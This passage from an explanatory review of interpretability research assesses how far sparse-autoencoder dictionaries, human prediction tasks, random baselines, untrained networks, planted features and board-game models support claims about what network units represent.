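A dictionary direction can also match a known feature almost perfectly while its unit does nothing when the feature is present. Bal trained a small network to store 32 artificial features in eight dimensions, and the network kept 22 of them. Bal then trained two TopK autoencoders with 128 units each, allowing four active units in one and 13 in the other. Bal counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some unit's direction was at least 0.90.

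The first dictionary recovered all 22 features by this measure, but for two of them the matching unit never activated when the feature was present. In the second dictionary, this happened for three of the 18 recovered features. Removing such a unit has no effect because its activation is already zero.

The cause is that the network had stored features 1 and 8 in opposite directions, as in h = f₁ − f₂, and the dictionary had one unit for both. This unit activated for feature 1 but not for feature 8, because its activation cannot be negative. Forcing the activation to be negative raised feature 8, with a specificity of 310. The unit's direction could therefore write feature 8 into the layer, although the unit could not detect it.

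This is a useful warning for anyone monitoring a model with dictionary units. However, the matches are good only if the sign is ignored. If a match had to point the same way as the feature, all five cases would count as features missing from the dictionary. Bal also tested a public GPT-2 dictionary on 83 concepts. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven had a match, and the matching unit for one of them never activated. These numbers are too small to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

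### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues organise such findings by the three levels of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at the next. Their main example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
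| Activation vectors predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activation vectors changes how often it refuses | This change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or the change works on new kinds of prompt |
| For one prompt, a particular change would have caused a refusal | The change would have worked in that run | The change would work on other prompts |

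A successful exchange shows that changing a direction is enough to change the output, but not that the network needs that direction or that no other would work. Similarly, adding a direction that makes a model more honest shows that researchers can control honesty this way, but the direction may not be the model's own variable for honesty. It may mix several features or work through a shortcut.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The figure depends on how one reads words such as "encodes", which they think can imply a counterfactual claim, though they acknowledge that many researchers may use it more loosely.

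They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for a claim about one specified change in one run. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with only the activation vector changed, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Showing that the change affected only refusal is harder and requires a separated feature.

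Some researchers prefer to judge methods by their success on practical tasks and set aside questions about the model's true variables. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail later. The precision they require depends on the purpose. A classifier can tolerate any invertible linear mixing of the features. Steering may need only the subspace containing a group of related concepts, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual features.

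## Checking against people, random directions and known answers

An intervention can show that a dictionary unit affects the output without showing that the unit's name is correct. Calling a unit "horns" is a guess about which inputs activate it, and researchers usually have no known correct answer to check the guess against. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the ground-truth problem. Researchers can still check whether people who have studied a unit can predict its behaviour, whether random directions do just as well, and whether a method works on a system whose features they already know.

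### Choosing between two images

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used human predictions to compare nine vision models, with 80 units from each. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes the task. A participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new images also activates it strongly. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that more capable models are not necessarily more interpretable.

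The experiment cost about $12,000, so Klindt and colleagues wrote a program to replace the participants. It picks whichever new image is more similar to one of the nine strongly activating images. Its choices matched people's fairly well in the early layers of one network, but less well in later layers, where one would expect features such as ears and horns.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, object that people can solve the task without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the new images does too, a participant can pick the other one without knowing what activates the unit. To measure this, they replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for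 ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

In the original experiment, the scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's own baseline, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 27 for ViT-B/32, so the ranking reverses. The control shows that the shortcut exists, but subtraction is only one way to correct for it. Suppose participants solve some trials by elimination, solve some of the others by understanding the unit, and guess the rest. ResNet-50's baseline of 60% then means that elimination solves 20% of its trials, since guessing gets half of the other 80% right. To reach 83%, participants have to solve about 57% of the remaining trials by understanding the unit. The same calculation for ViT-B/32 also gives about 57%, so the two networks would be tied.

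### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks in which participants had no wrong answer to rule out. They trained TopK autoencoders on the final representations of six vision transformers. Two were trained with labels, and four were *foundation models*, general-purpose networks that engineers adapt to many tasks. For each of 559 images, they selected the three dictionary units that mattered most to a classifier built on the model. Participants studied the nine images that activated a unit most, heatmaps of where it responded in them, and a synthetic image that activates it strongly.

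In the pointing task, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the unit to respond. Let p be the share of the image's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked pixel, and let m be the share with a value below the image's average. The score is

s = p / (2m) if p < m, and s = ½ + (p − m) / (2(1 − m)) otherwise.

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call chance level. But a random click scores 0.75 − m/2 on average, where m is the share of pixels below average. If a unit responds to one small area and 70% of pixels are below average, a random click scores only 0.40 on average. Guessing would therefore give focused units like this lower scores than diffuse ones.

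In the describing task, participants wrote what they thought the unit represented. *Plausibility* is the similarity between a description and crops from the unit's top images, as measured by the image-and-text model CLIP. *Agreement* is the similarity between different participants' descriptions of the same unit. The table gives the median results from 377 participants, with pointing scores multiplied by 100:

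| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, the supervised model the same size as the four foundation models, scored higher than all of them on pointing, plausibility and agreement. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, although its pointing and agreement scores were the lowest. When Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with a different kind of heatmap, ViT-B stayed first, but the smaller supervised model fell behind DINOv3 and CLIP.

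Supervised models may have had an advantage because the dictionaries, the test images and the classifier that selected the units all came from ImageNet. If the supervised models were trained on ImageNet's labels, as such baselines usually are, their most important units would tend to match objects people can easily name.

Colin and colleagues tested six models, which is too few to support their conclusion that interpretability is uncorrelated with capability. With six models, a correlation needs to exceed about 0.8 in size to be statistically significant. The three interpretability measures had correlations of −0.48 to −0.60 with ImageNet accuracy and −0.54 to −0.77 with performance at dividing images into labelled regions. A real trade-off could easily produce correlations of this size. On a third benchmark, which tests whether a model can group the parts of one object, the correlations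 were close to zero. The results are better evidence that interpretability does not increase with capability than that the two are unrelated.

The best predictor of interpretability was *locality*, or how concentrated a unit's response is within an image. It correlated at 0.91 with pointing and 0.99 with plausibility. The tasks themselves may explain part of these correlations. Even if a unit tracked outdoor scenes perfectly, participants would have no obvious place to click, and a small crop might not show what the unit's images have in common.

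### Patterns in the top examples of random directions

Top examples can also suggest a meaning that the unit doesn't have. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated single neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, its top examples described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

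To test how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top examples or randomly drawn sentences. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top examples for neurons (80%), 27 of the 33 for random directions (82%) and 4 of the 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences (14%). Only one annotator found a pattern in another 11 of the randomly drawn sets, so at least one annotator found a pattern in about half of the 29.

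The patterns in the top examples are mostly real, but they are not specific to the neuron. The inputs furthest out along almost any direction tend to be close neighbours, as with Szegedy and colleagues' digits. Each collection of text also occupies its own part of the activation space, so the sentences at the far end differ between collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, and they recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

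This seems to conflict with *Network Dissection*, where rotating a layer at random removed most of the matches between units and concepts. However, both the networks and the standards differ. A unit in that study had to match the outlines of a named concept across a whole collection of images, which is much harder than having ten top examples with something in common.

### Dictionaries with random parts

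Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same control to whole dictionaries. They kept some parts of an autoencoder at or near random values, trained the rest as usual, and compared the results with fully trained autoencoders. In one version, the units' directions stayed random while the encoder learned when to activate them. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random while the directions and activation thresholds were trained. In a third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values.

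The table gives results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 units and an average of 160 active at a time. Each probing score is the accuracy of a probe limited to one or five units.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
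| Fixed random directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Fixed random directions, drawn to match the data's covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained dictionaries, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. They take the best baseline for each score, so these figures come from different baselines. No single baseline matched the trained dictionary on everything. Across three layers in two language models, the trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at one-unit probing in 21 comparisons and at editing in 20.

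The editing score also makes the gap look smaller than it is. The test swaps some of the units' activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely at the first and succeed completely at the second. The trained dictionary scored 0.22 above that baseline, and fixed random directions scored about 0.06 above it. In a later layer of the same model, every dictionary scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so their agreement there means very little.

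The third version, whose directions stayed near their random start, did edit as well as the trained dictionary, but a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of freedom. Let r be a random starting direction and f the direction of a real feature, both of length one. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions they are almost at right angles, so the unit could learn

d = 0.8r + 0.6f,

which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. A limit of 0.95 would allow a similarity of only 0.31. Korznikov and colleagues tried this limit too, and the editing score fell only to 0.68. Good editing therefore does not seem to require directions that closely match the model's features.

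Automated descriptions distinguished the dictionaries even less. A language model described each unit from its top examples, and a second model used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the unit. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the trained dictionary and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their random starting values. Half of the test passages were random text that did not activate the unit, so even a vague description could do well. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a description better supported if it succeeds on deliberately chosen near misses.

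A dictionary with fixed random directions still has an encoder that learns when each unit should be active. The high scores are therefore more reason to doubt that a unit's direction is meaningful than to doubt its activations.

### Untrained transformers

Another check compares trained networks with random ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model then described each autoencoder unit and used the description to judge whether marks in a text showed where the unit was active. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. In a control where every occurrence of a word received a new random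 vector, the scores were close to chance.

The descriptions of units in random models need not be wrong. Suppose the input vector is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are their directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z,

which is a sum of the same few features along new directions. An autoencoder can find units for particular words in this layer, and a description such as "the word *because*" will predict them well. These units represent something in the input, but training has not created them.

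Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later units represented more abstract properties, while most units in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The average description score did not show this difference, so a researcher who wants to attribute a unit to training should compare what the units respond to as well as how well descriptions predict their activations.

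### Planted features

Researchers don't know the true features in real data, but they can plant features in artificial data and compare them with the units that an autoencoder learns.

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with one recovering only 3. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so recovery was possible. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7% to 9%, almost all of them common features. TopK's advantage did not appear on Gemma, where versions with random parts again scored close to the trained one.

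A good test compares both the directions and the activations with the known answers. Some of Bal's units matched a feature's direction but never activated for that feature. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which an encoder compensates for wrong directions by using related units.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the benchmarks on artificial data with 16,384 planted features. Many are arranged in trees where a child feature can occur only with its parent, the condition that produces absorption. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries of 4,096 units and measured how closely each matched the planted directions. A further dictionary was built to be exact, using the true directions and strengths of 4,096 features.

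One benchmark, called *spurious correlation removal*, starts with a deliberately biased probe. In the language version, every doctor in the training examples may be male, so a probe for profession also relies on gender. The benchmark removes the units most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the standard setting, which removes ten units, the exact dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. One possible reason is that the exact dictionary has a single unit for the unwanted feature, so removing nine more can only do damage. When the benchmark removed 500 units, dictionaries that matched the planted directions better tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

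Another benchmark removes the units that matter most to one class and checks whether probes for related classes still work. At the standard setting, its score had a correlation of −0.03 with how well the dictionary matched the planted directions. Both benchmarks are meant to measure whether a dictionary separates features, but a good score on either is poor evidence that it does. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, with 500 units removed, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained.

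Probing with a few units did much better. With four units, probe accuracy correlated at 0.76 with the match to the planted directions. With 16 units, however, nearly every trained dictionary had an accuracy above 0.99, while average similarity to the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can therefore help rank dictionaries, but a high score doesn't show that the best one is right. This is consistent with the high probing scores of Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines.

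Small improvements are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a nested dictionary on Gemma, each from three random starts. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished differences between the variants from chance differences between runs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each random start.

Planted features cannot test every benchmark, because some benchmarks, such as those that use automated descriptions or edit facts about Paris, require real language. Data with planted features also rely on the assumption that activation vectors are sums of directions, so a method could score perfectly on them and still split a circular representation of weekdays into arbitrary pieces.

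### Board games with a known state

Models trained on records of chess or Othello games come closer to real networks. The model receives only the moves, but the moves determine the position, so a researcher can work out what is on every square after each move. If a unit is supposed to represent a knight on f3, the researcher can compare its activations across all positions with and without a knight there. This tests both sides of the feature's boundary, whereas top examples test only one.

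As Heap and colleagues report, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that sparse autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from models with random weights. Comparison with known positions therefore revealed the effect of training, while automated descriptions of language models often did not. Heap and colleagues caution that games differ from language. The word "serendipitous" is rare and has a specific meaning, but a useful chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, may not be rare.

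An answer key can also list the wrong variables, as the probes for disc colour in Othello showed. A good dictionary would score badly against such a key.

### Comparing the checks

| Check | What it measures | Which demand it bears on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two images | Whether people can recognise another input that activates a unit | Bounded | People may eliminate the wrong image without understanding the unit |
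| Pointing and describing | Whether people can predict where a unit responds and agree on what it represents | Bounded | Features with no clear location score badly, and near misses go untested |
| Top examples of random directions | Whether the patterns found for neurons are more common than for arbitrary directions | Identified | Ten extreme examples may hide differences over the rest of the range |
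| Dictionaries with random parts | Whether a good score requires learned directions or a learned encoder | Identified | The remaining parts still learn, and doing nothing may already earn a high score |
| Untrained networks | Whether a result depends on the network's training | Identified | Similar averages can conceal different kinds of unit |
| Planted features | Whether a method recovers the right directions and activates them on the right inputs | All three | Real features may not be sparse sums of directions |
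| Board games | Whether units match known facts about the position | Identified and bounded | The network may use variables that are missing from the answer key |

In the vision models that Colin and colleagues studied, reproducibility was a poor guide to whether people could predict what a unit would do. The researchers trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start and counted how many of the original units had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. DINOv2 had the most reproducible dictionary, with counterparts for 83.7% of its units, but the lowest pointing score. CLIP had counterparts for only 50.1% of its units and a pointing score almost nine points higher. Leaving out the units without counterparts changed no model's pointing score by more than about three points.
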